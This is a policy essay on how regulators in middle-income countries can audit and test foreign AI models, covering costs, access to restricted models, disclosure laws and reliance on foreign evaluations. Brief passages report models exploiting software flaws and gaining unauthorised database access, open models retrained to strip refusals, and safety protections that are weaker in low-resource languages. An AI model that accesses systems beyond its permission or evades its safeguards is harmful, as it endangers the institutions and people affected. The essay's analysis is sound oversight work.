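Suppose a supervisor uses a company's model to draft inspection reports, a bank uses the same model to write summaries, and the supervisor must also review that model. This can cause problems even if nobody behaves badly. The supervisor's questions about the model pass through the company's servers, and the company may keep a record of them unless the contract forbids it. The company can also raise prices or withdraw a service that the supervisor's staff rely on every day, which gives the supervisor a reason to be lenient. When the staff need technical help to interpret a result, the most convenient expert to ask may be the company's own engineer.

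A Swiss audit firm may not sell consultancy to a bank it audits. A supervisor could adopt a similar rule and refuse to use a developer's model in any case that concerns that developer. It would then need a second supplier, or an open-weight model on its own machines for sensitive work. To run its own model, a small agency would have to buy hardware and find someone to maintain it, for only a few cases a year. The quarter of regulators in the Cambridge survey that used no foundation models have none of these conflicts so far, and could write such a rule before they sign their first contract.

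### Who audits AI models

Talita Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses "assurance" to mean any process of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and reporting the result, including audits, evaluations and certificates. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, who work for civil society groups, universities and assurance firms.

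Some providers are commercial firms, such as Asenion, based in Canada and Sweden. In 2025 it took part in a Singaporean pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing specialists from nine locations, including several in Southeast Asia. Asenion worked with a Taiwanese company whose recruitment software has customers in the region. Other providers are research or civil society groups, including Tattle in India and the Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence in Kenya. Tattle brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse to write about 1,000 test prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

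The market for AI assurance in middle-income countries is probably small. One interviewee told Dias that the buyers were mainly companies with foreign clients, and that their interest came from rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI Act. Local certification bodies often lack the money and staff to add AI to their work. A count of auditors would be hard to interpret because the job has no settled professional requirements. Brazil's AI bill, as drafted, would let regulators accredit auditors. Dias warns that very demanding requirements could put local practitioners out of business, because they often enter the field by unusual routes and struggle to obtain internationally recognised credentials.

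The standard that auditors can most easily use is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out the policies and procedures an organisation should have for managing the risks of AI. Auditors also work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the conformity assessments in the EU's AI Act. The shopkeeper's bank could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it has a bias policy, a responsible manager and a schedule of reviews, while its loan system still treated the two districts differently.

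A certificate still has some value. In the Cambridge survey, most financial firms did not monitor their models for bias, and a bank that has to write down who is responsible may start doing so. But a certificate has the same limits as the Swiss regulatory audit, and an agency that accepts certificates in place of tests will mainly learn which banks do their paperwork well.

The computing for a test can cost little. Dias cites Stanford University's HELM, a comparison of 30 language models that required $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. It involved 17.4 million queries, or about 580,000 per model. The test of the shopkeeper's bank needs roughly 3,100 applications, so the fees would be trivial.

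Labour costs far more. To measure bias in India, evaluators had to adapt an existing test that omitted caste. Before the first experiment, they checked every question template, added new ones, hired people to judge whether these made sense locally, translated them into seven languages, had translators correct the results and devised new measures.

If an audit takes three specialists 20 working days and the firm charges $1,000 a day for each, the bill is $60,000. Employing three specialists at the salaries a central bank in an upper-middle-income country pays its risk specialists would cost about $100,000 a year. An agency that needed one audit a year would therefore save money by buying it, and one that needed two or more would save money by hiring. If the agency had to double salaries to attract anyone, hiring would save money only if it needed at least four audits a year. These rates are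 illustrative, but a small agency that needs audits only occasionally has a sound financial reason to buy them, even if it could recruit.

Who pays also affects how many audits take place. If banks pay, the agency can order more audits than its own budget would cover. If the agency pays, it controls the work but may run out of money partway through the year. Under a levy, all banks pay into a fund and the agency chooses the auditors, so no bank pays its examiner directly. But a finance ministry may try to control the fund, as some do with the fees that bank supervisors collect.

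### The Partnership on AI's advice

Dias offers developing countries five strategies:

- Decide what needs checking through a national assessment of AI risks, with local experts and affected communities taking part.
- Choose methods that suit each risk and the country's means.
- Build capacity through training, computing, test data and steady funding.
- Set criteria in laws, guidelines or standards that leave room for local conditions.
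- Cooperate with other countries to share knowledge and costs.

The first strategy is the most useful for an agency about to hire outside experts, because it helps the agency decide what to ask them. A foreign audit firm would not test for caste, or for a district in the shopkeeper's country, unless someone told it to. But national assessments can become long documents that nobody uses, and a bank supervisor could make a good start with its own complaints file.

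Dias suggests that where technical testing is difficult, countries may begin by checking companies' procedures and auditors' professional competence. This is realistic, but it carries the Swiss risk that the easier check becomes permanent. Dias also lists companies among the possible sources of funding and cites Google's $1 billion investment in Africa's digital economy, part of which went to training and certification. A country might take such money for general computer training, but it would be unwise to let a developer pay for training the people who will audit its models.

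### Information capture

A regulator is captured when an industry shapes the regulator's decisions to suit itself. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel from the Canadian research institute Mila, describes information capture, which needs no bribes or job offers. Companies overwhelm the regulator with complex material or share only the evidence that favours them. A regulator that cannot check the evidence or find another source ends up relying on the industry's account when it decides.

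Understaffed agencies are the most exposed because they depend most on outside help. von Knebel adds that access to outside expertise can increase dependence over time if the agency doesn't learn from it. The brief cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing certify much of its own work. This contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, in which critical safety problems went unnoticed.

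Paying an independent expert is a partial remedy because it gives the agency a source that doesn't work for the company under review. But the expert's independence depends on its other business. An AI audit firm that reviews one bank for the regulator may hope to sell audits to other banks, or may need a developer's cooperation to get more than black-box access. A small market may have only two or three qualified firms, all with the same clients.

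The case for hiring outside experts anyway is that it lets a small agency start at once. Building skill in-house can take five years or more, which is too long for the shopkeeper to wait, while an outside firm could test her bank within months. The agency would have a real case to learn from, and other banks would notice. Some capture may even be tolerable. Von Knebel cites the scholars Carpenter and Moss, who distinguish strong capture, which is worse than having no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation worse than it could be. An agency that relies too much on a competent audit firm is probably only weakly captured, and so still better than no agency.

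I find no good answer to this for black-box tests, because the results are easy to check.

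## Can a regulator examine a model built abroad?

An agency's own staff, or a firm it hires, can examine only as much of a foreign model as the developer makes available. The model reaches an importing country as an online service or as weights that anyone can download. Developers also publish documents about it or file them with governments elsewhere. These forms of access differ in which of the four supervisory tasks they allow.

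| Route | Checking local use | Black-box testing | Judging the developer's evidence | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Yes, through the deployer's files and logs | Yes, if the terms of service or local law permit it | Only by testing whether published results hold up | No |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, through the deployer's files and logs | Yes, on a version that stays fixed | Yes, where the developer has published its tests, because staff can rerun them | In part: the weights, but no training records or internal results |
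| Published documents | Little help | Help in choosing what to test | Yes, within what the developer published | No |
| Documents filed with a foreign government | No | No | Only if that government shares them | No |

A regulator that tests a model through an online service gets the same access as any paying customer. Each answer depends on the model, the developer's standing instructions to it and any filters on questions and answers, and an outside tester can't separate their effects. If the developer loosens a filter after the test, the service may behave differently even though the model's weights are the same. The developer can also close the tester's account. A bank supervisor is better placed than most regulators because it can make the bank run the tests through the bank's own account, on the same system the bank uses for its customers.

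Hosting a foreign model on local machines gives a regulator little extra access to the model itself. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, Anthropic serves Indian customers from rented capacity in Amazon's Indian data centres. This means customers' data can stay in India, within reach of its courts. But the machines belong to an American company, and an Indian regulator can still only send the model questions.

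When a model's weights can be downloaded, a regulator in Accra has almost the same access to it as one in Washington. Its engineers can rerun a test on the same model a year later, or retrain the model to remove its refusals and see how it could help a criminal. But banks mostly use closed models. In the Cambridge survey, far more financial firms used OpenAI, which doesn't release the weights of its best models, than DeepSeek, which releases its weights. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones. And if nobody at the developer answers a foreign regulator's questions, the bank has to correct any fault itself.

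### What developers must disclose

Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. The report must list the model's supported languages and intended uses, summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain behind the law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

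A regulator in Lima can read the published reports for free. They are more credible than marketing because a developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million, though that is a small sum for a company of this size. Even a reviewer who has never run an evaluation can compare the reports from different years and ask why a test described in last year's is missing from this year's.

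The documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish would not help the shopkeeper much. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A list of supported languages doesn't show that anyone tested the model on loan applications in them. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets or security.

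It is harder to rely on another jurisdiction for verification. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are not public, and the office only has to publish an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model does serious harm within their borders. For now, a middle-income country would have to pass its own law to get them and persuade a foreign company to obey it. California itself is short of people to check models, and Singer and colleagues think it must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. One member of their writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the regulator and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group of people.

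The EU's AI Act requires more paperwork on ordinary uses. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits, and keep technical documentation ready for the European Commission. The Act gives a bank in Nairobi no clear right to any of the unpublished material. But the developer has already written the information for companies that build on its model, so sending it to Nairobi would take almost no work, and a supervisor could tell its banks to ask for it. The Commission may share confidential files with foreign authorities, but only under an agreement that protects them.

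A regulator can also obtain its own documents by requiring local firms to produce them. India's telecoms regulator has proposed that operators adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious AI incidents to it, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Such reports would not cover how a developer trained its model, but they would show where it fails in India, which the developer may not know.

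### What a test costs

An illustrative calculation suggests that a shortage of computing is not the main reason poor agencies can't run black-box tests on models, although they often blame it. Suppose a regulator asks a model 2,000 questions in each of five languages, ten times each, and each run uses 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words, which developers charge for). The test would use 100 million tokens and cost $1,000 at $10 per million tokens, or $5,000 at $50 per million. A model that reasons at length before answering might use 10,000 tokens per run, which would raise the cost to $10,000 at the lower price.

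Running an open model is no more expensive. A model with 700 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 700 gigabytes, so it needs a server with about eight large AI chips. If the regulator rents the server for $24 an hour and it produces 1,000 tokens a second, 100 million tokens take about 28 hours and cost less than $700.

The ten repetitions are the most wasteful part of the plan. For the share of questions a model answers correctly in one language, the usual margin of error is

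margin = 1.96 × √[(B + W ÷ k) ÷ n]

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of times the tester asks each one, B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose the model gets half the answers right, with B at 0.20 and W at 0.05. Asking 2,000 questions once gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points. Asking them ten times costs ten times as much and narrows the margin only to 2.0 points. With 4,000 questions asked once, the margin falls to 1.5 points for a fifth of the tokens.

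Repeating a test is worth the expense when harmful answers are rare. If a model gives harmful advice one time in twenty, a single attempt will catch it 5% of the time, and ten attempts will catch it about 40% of the time.

The agency needs more good questions, and people have to write them. Writing 2,000 questions at half an hour each takes 1,000 hours. Translating them into four more languages at ten minutes per translation takes about 1,330 hours, and checking 2,000 answers by hand at three minutes each takes 100 hours. At $15 an hour, the labour comes to about $36,500, slightly more than the average yearly pay of a risk specialist at an upper-middle-income central bank. The model's fee would be under 3% of the total.

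Tests of AI agents cost more to run. An agent attempting a long task, such as breaking into a practice network, may reread its own notes at every step and use millions of tokens in one attempt. Running 200 tasks ten times each, at two million tokens per attempt, would take four billion tokens, or $40,000 at $10 per million. The bill might be lower, because developers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. The full $40,000 would be a large expense for a small office, and slightly more than the fees for commercial models in Stanford's HELM comparison. Somebody also has to build the tasks and make sure that an agent can't pass them by a shortcut, which takes rarer skills than translating questions.

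Computing power becomes the main obstacle only when an agency wants to retrain a large open model many times, which a bank regulator rarely needs to do.

### Access that no fee buys

Regulators cannot buy access to some models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, under Project Glasswing. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose partners for which a successful attack could have far-reaching effects, in some cases on more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but few institutions in a country of 20 million people would rank high by that criterion.

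In April, officials of the Reserve Bank of India discussed the risks with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, and India's payments authority tried to secure early access along with a few banks, according to NDTV. Some institutions in rich countries were also waiting for access. El Cronista, citing the Financial Times, reported that senior executives of a large bank and a financial infrastructure group in Europe had not been able to test the model. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026) reports that in May Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on flaws that Mythos had found. Such a briefing helps a central bank repair its systems but doesn't let it check what the model can do.

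India's attempt to obtain Mythos is the best documented in a middle-income country, but accounts of it conflict. The Reserve Bank's governor told a press conference that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet given access to it, though the bank had already issued advisories to the firms it supervises (The Economic Times, *RBI says it is fully prepared for Anthropic's frontier AI model Mythos*). In early June, Rediff cited unnamed sources as saying that fewer than ten Indian organisations had it, some of them government agencies. Both may be right, since the governor might not have known about another agency's arrangement.

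Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department then told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers to ensure it complied. They stayed off for almost three weeks, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T, and some companies moved to Chinese models in the meantime. By 28 June the government had approved restoring some access to Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026).

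The order may explain why India was still asking in July. By then its officials were dealing with Washington as well as the company. In late June the United States called its talks with India on releasing advanced models a "sensitive national security" matter (Webindia123, *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, 2026). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, acknowledged in July that US export restrictions were a hurdle (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026).

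Before India had access to Mythos, CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, set up a "war room" where staff used other models to search software for flaws and practised for Mythos's arrival. Krishnan put the value of these substitutes at 60% to 70%, but two reports ten days apart differ on what the figure measures. In Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), it is the share of the planned testing that existing models could do, while in the later IANS report it is how much of Mythos's ability they offer. Either way, the figure is an official's estimate, but it suggests that an agency without access to the newest model can do a good part of the work with models it can buy.

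CERT-In obtained Mythos by early November, about seven months after Anthropic announced it. Officials told reporters that the agency would begin slowly, and Free Press Journal describes tests with limited data in an isolated environment. CERT-In wants the model mainly to find weaknesses in Indian software. It can also learn what Mythos can do, but only by sending inputs and reading outputs, so it still has only black-box access.

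Latin American governments had less success. In September, authorities in seven countries, including Brazil, reported difficulty getting access to Mythos, and the situation was similar with an OpenAI project, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). Brazil's central bank has built AI tools for longer than almost any other supervisor in a middle-income country, but its skill didn't get Brazil priority access. This is a problem for the gradualists, whose plan explains how an agency can learn to use access but not how it can get it.

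India had more to bargain with. Aishwarya Lakshmi T notes that 5.8% of Anthropic's customers in 2025 came from India, and the company opened an office in Bengaluru and hired an Indian head of policy. India's government also raised the matter in bilateral talks with the US, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. Few middle-income countries can offer a comparable market or expect the same attention from the US government.

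### Models that never leave the developer

The leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released to anyone. A middle-income regulator's usual powers all depend on a product being on its market, and with these models it has no local use to check, no service to query and no deployer to question.

A regulator has reason to examine models built abroad even if no local firm uses them, because they could cause harm across borders. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A model that no Peruvian firm has ever used could therefore attack a bank in Lima. According to the Cambridge survey, quoted in The Standard, regulators generally hold financial firms responsible for harms such as cyberattacks, whoever supplied the AI, but this becomes harder with more autonomous systems run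 by outside vendors. It would be harder still with an unreleased model, because the bank would not be the developer's customer.

SB 53 covers part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, but the public doesn't receive these summaries. The EU's Act attaches its duties mainly to models on the EU market, and its preamble suggests an exception for models that a company uses for purely internal processes that serve no customer and affect nobody's rights. An importing country is left to protect itself as it would against any skilled attacker, by making banks patch their systems quickly, test their defences and report break-ins, which bank supervisors already know how to do.

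### Orders without audits

Regulators in middle-income countries have nevertheless made foreign AI companies change their behaviour, and they did it without examining a model.

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The ANPD's evidence was Meta's new privacy policy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* recounts that the authority upheld the order on review and then considered a plan from Meta. Meanwhile, Meta suspended generative AI features it had already launched in Brazil, according to Verdict.

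The authority lifted the order on 30 August. According to Digital Policy Alert, Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, describe the training more precisely in its privacy notice and tell people of their right to object. Digital Watch's *Meta complies with Brazil's data protection demands* adds that the notices went out by email and on the platforms the following week. With the order lifted, Meta could train on the data of users who didn't object.

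Europe's experience was similar. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta told Ireland's regulator of its European training plans in March 2024 and paused them in June after the regulator raised concerns. Brazil may have had an easier time because Meta had just given way in Europe. But Brazil had more than one success. In December 2024 the ANPD gave X Corp five days to stop training AI on the data of users under 18. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data* reports this order, naming Meta in its title but X in its text.

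Ronaldo Lemos, of a Rio de Janeiro think-tank, told Fortune (2024) that with the Meta order Brazil had punished the one large technology company that had announced its plans clearly and in advance, and that others would learn to reveal less. This is a risk for a regulator that depends on voluntary documents, and a good reason to make disclosure compulsory and penalize companies that withhold information.

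In Grok's case, the evidence was public because users were posting sexualised images of women and children that the chatbot had made. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026 and judged their replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance", according to Fortune (2026). Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later.

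Malaysia lifted its restriction in late January after confirming that the company had added safeguards, according to Marketing-Interactive. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Indonesia conditionally restored access on 1 February, after X committed in writing to obey Indonesian law. Officials said they would keep checking whether the measures worked and could block the service again. An official can check a promise like this by typing the prompts that used to produce the images into a phone.

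The two governments don't deserve all the credit, since regulators in Europe and elsewhere in Asia were condemning Grok at the same time. The cases were also unusually easy because anyone could see the harm, the law against it was clear, and local users could manage without the chatbot for three weeks. None of this is true of the shopkeeper's case. Nobody can tell from one refusal that a bank's system treats two districts differently, and blocking the model would stop the bank's other work.

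Since August 2026 the European Commission has had much broader powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the limit is $300 million, whereas Brazil's daily fine would have reached about $3.3 million after a year.

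A middle-income parliament could easily copy these articles, but the threat behind them works only if developers don't want to lose the country's market, and the evaluation requires engineers who know what to do with source code. A more modest way to get the same evidence is through banks. A supervisor can forbid them to build lending systems on any model unless its supplier permits testing, gives notice of new versions and reports serious faults. Several developers compete for that business, so one that refused would lose more than the bank would. The rule would not give anyone the weights of a frontier model, but it would provide enough access to test the two districts.

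## Can countries rely on each other's evaluations?

Contracts with suppliers may give a supervisor enough access to compare the two districts, but that comparison probably won't show her whether the same model could help a criminal break into the bank. Institutes and companies abroad have tested some models for this ability. Using another authority's assessment to reach one's own regulatory decision is called reliance. Minimalists need reliance to work because they leave most testing of the models themselves to others.

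### Who decides and who answers for mistakes

Countries can share the work of testing in several ways, and in each of them somebody different ends up holding the risk.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What crosses the border | Who decides | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A foreign authority | Its decision | The foreign authority, in effect | The local government, which had no say |
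| Use of a foreign report | A foreign authority | Its findings, ideally with methods and raw results | The local regulator | The local regulator |
| Joint testing | Several authorities together | Questions, methods and results | Each regulator for its own market | Each regulator for its own decision; usually nobody for a fault in the shared method |
| Shared tools | Each regulator | Software or test questions | Each regulator | Each regulator, even if the fault lies in software it didn't write |

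Suppose a foreign institute has tested the model behind the shopkeeper's bank and found that it refuses to help with fraud. The supervisor asks for the full report, which the institute may need the developer's consent to share because it contains confidential material. She checks that the bank uses the version the institute tested, with the same safeguards switched on. Then she reads the test questions, finds that they were all in English, and has her staff try a few dozen in the languages local fraudsters use. She decides whether the bank may keep the model only after these checks, and she records her reasons because her parliament will question her, not the foreign institute, if the model later helps a fraudster.

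The tempting shortcut is to read the institute's conclusion and stop there, which amounts to recognition without a law that allows it.

Europe has tried recognition in banking, with bad results in one famous case. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, could take deposits in Britain and the Netherlands on its Icelandic licence, and Iceland's supervisor was responsible for judging whether it was sound. When the bank failed in October 2008, the British and Dutch governments repaid most savers, at a cost of about €4 billion, and spent years trying to recover the money from Iceland. In 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken the rules by failing to pay. The two governments eventually got their money back from the bank's remaining assets, but until then they bore the cost of the failure of a bank whose supervisor they did not control.

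### What host supervisors learn in colleges

When a bank operates in several countries, its home supervisor usually convenes a supervisory college, a regular meeting of the authorities that oversee the bank's parts. The home supervisor presents its view of the whole group, the host supervisors report on the local subsidiaries, and members may plan inspections together. The college can't give orders, and each authority keeps its own powers and responsibilities.

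How much a host country's supervisor learns depends heavily on the country's size. A subsidiary can be the largest bank in a small country and make up less than 1% of its parent's assets. Home supervisors often share more with a core college of supervisors from the countries that matter most to the group than with a wider college. Foreign groups own nearly all of Botswana's commercial banks, so its central bank needs information about the parent companies far more than their home supervisors need information about Botswana.

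A home supervisor has the most reason to withhold information when the parent bank is in trouble, which is also when the host supervisor most needs it. If the host learns of the trouble, it may order the local subsidiary to keep its cash in the country, which can make the parent fail sooner.

Supervisory colleges publish very little, so there is little evidence of what host supervisors learn from them. In its reviews of colleges during the 2010s, the Basel Committee reported progress, but also found that confidentiality laws and staff shortages still limited what members could share, and that home and host supervisors expected different things from a college. An AI regulator would most want to know how often hosts changed a decision because of something they heard in a college, but I know of no measurement of this.

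CGAP recommends that financial authorities in poorer countries explore several models for AI, including supervisory colleges. A college for a frontier developer would need a home supervisor to convene it. The best candidates so far are the European Commission and California's Office of Emergency Services, but neither supervises a developer as closely as a central bank supervises a bank. Middle-income countries would probably be peripheral members. Membership might still be useful if members had to report serious incidents to everyone at once, because a host country's regulator could then act without waiting for the home authority to judge an incident important.

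### Shared software

Sharing tools raises fewer problems of trust, since no authority has to reveal what it thinks of a firm. The best example among supervisors is the Banking Supervision Application, which 21 central banks in Africa and Asia share, according to CGAP. Software of this kind collects the returns that banks file, checks them for errors and calculates the ratios that examiners need. The central banks plan to add AI features to the shared application. CGAP thinks shared resources may appeal most to small authorities and those with tight budgets.

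The arrangement is attractive because 21 central banks have much the same need. International standards define capital ratios, so a programmer can write the formula once. Fair lending has no such formula, and a test that works in one country may miss the groups that face discrimination in another. A shared AI testing tool would therefore have to keep the questions separate from the software that sends them and logs the answers, so that each country could add or replace questions. The AI institutes of Singapore and Britain already publish such software for anyone to use.

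Sharing some of the questions saves money too. At the labour rates in the earlier example, a country that wrote 2,000 questions, translated them into one local language and checked the answers by hand would spend about $21,500, including $15,000 for writing. If five countries split the writing but each did its own translation and checking, each would pay about $9,500. The saving depends on the five wanting to ask the same questions. It would be sensible for them to share questions on subjects such as fraud and violence, and for each to write its own on local lending.

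### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Medicines regulators rely on foreign assessments more than most other regulators do, because few countries can review every new drug themselves. Under World Health Organization guidance, a regulator may give great weight to another authority's assessment but still makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. It must also confirm that the product on sale is the same as the one the other authority assessed.

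Under one WHO procedure, once WHO has assessed a drug, it can send its full confidential reports to participating national regulators if the manufacturer agrees. Those regulators aim to decide on the drug within 90 days. If a drug might work differently in another population, a regulator can ask for a bridging study, a small local trial that checks whether the foreign results hold. The few dozen local-language questions in the fraud example serve the same purpose for an AI model.

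WHO also grades regulators on four maturity levels. Level 1 means that some elements of a regulatory system exist, and level 3 means that the system is stable and works well as a whole. Tanzania was the first African country to reach level 3, in December 2018. By August 2025 nine had reached it, and the World Bank classed seven of them as middle-income: Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Middle-income countries outside Africa, including India and Viet Nam, have also reached it, at least for vaccines.

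Medicines regulators usually took a long time to reach WHO's maturity level 3. Tanzania's was about 15 years old when it did and Nigeria's nearly 30, though both may have met the standard earlier, since WHO introduced the levels only in the 2010s. The regulator in Rwanda, a low-income country, was founded in 2018 and reached level 3 in under seven years. At Rwanda's pace, an AI regulator that opened in 2027 would reach a comparable level around 2034, which is close to the estimate from the central banks' experience with AI tools.

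Much of this would carry over to AI, but drug companies have a reason to cooperate that AI developers lack. A company can't sell a medicine in Ghana until Ghana's regulator approves it, so it is willing to send the reports that speed up approval. Hardly any country requires a developer to seek approval before people there use its model. A bank supervisor could create a similar incentive by letting banks use only models whose developers give the supervisor the full report of any outside evaluator. Unlike a pill, an online model may also change after it is approved.

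### The network of AI testing institutes

The closest thing to a system for relying on other countries' AI evaluations is a network of government institutes that began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the British institute (UK AISI, 2026). Kenya is the only middle-income member, so India, Brazil and Indonesia would have to rely on evaluations from a network they don't belong to.

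The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a shift towards rigorous and comparable methods, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Comparable methods help a country that wants to rely on others' results, because it can't combine British and Japanese scores unless both institutes measured the same thing.

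The network's most relevant work for middle-income countries is a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, which aimed to find out whether and how results change with the language used (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, 2026) lists participants from nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States.

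*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of evaluation projects in Africa, reconstructs how Singapore chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and ran them on its own platform in ten languages. The institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points, so a regulator in Nairobi who judged one model by the other's score would have been badly wrong.

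The models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions. An automatic scorer might mistake the disclaimer for a refusal, so it matters that people who read Kiswahili checked the answers.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates Kenya's role much lower and classes the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili answers, wrote the section on them and received credit as co-authors. But others picked both models and decided what to measure. Kenya has not rerun the test, and the records mention no right for it to do any of these things. The participating institutes discussed the categories of harm, but Singapore built the tools that applied them.

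The label is a little harsh. Both models have downloadable weights, so Kenya could rerun the Kiswahili part without anyone's permission, and a right that the records don't mention may still exist. Writing up the results also teaches more than labelling answers does. But the criticism is right that deciding what counts as harm in Kenya and how to measure it would have built the most skill. Kenya could have done that without matching Singapore's computers or budget.

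Another study supports the finding on languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages: English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The 75 exclude requests about copyright, which turned out to measure ability more than safety. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 in 375 attempts.

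These numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. All eight requests that produced unsafe answers in Swahili produced safe ones in English. If language made no difference, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that the unsafe answer would be the Swahili one in all eight would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. For Tagalog, which had five mismatches, the probability is 1 in 32, which is weaker evidence.

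Some of the gap may come from errors in the machine translation of the requests, or from the judge, another small model that may read Yoruba poorly. The test took about two hours on one consumer computer. A regulator could repeat it within a week on any open model its banks use, with native speakers in place of the automatic judge.

### Proposals for shared evaluation

Leaders made several proposals for international testing in the autumn of 2026. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led one of them, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which was published on 21 September. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess risks. It calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that countries in every region can obtain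 "trusted evaluation". It also proposes that UN members explore a new international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds.

Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye were among the first signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories a day later, and the number had passed 30 by mid-October. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, were not among the first to sign. The promise of trusted evaluation for every region has no budget or deadline, so for now governments can mainly use it as a text to quote when they ask for a report.

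The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on AI capacity in November. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks countries should consider the problem, their resources and their priorities when choosing whether to use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own. It considers data the most reusable investment and the one that currently gets the least funding. It also thinks countries that adapt narrower models can avoid many of AI's risks.

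That last point is true of the systems a country chooses to run, but not of foreign chatbots that anyone can reach. According to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), people can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital texts. Test sets written with native speakers let a country see how a system performs in its own conditions. These sets remain useful when the next model comes out, which is a good reason to fund them before computing power.

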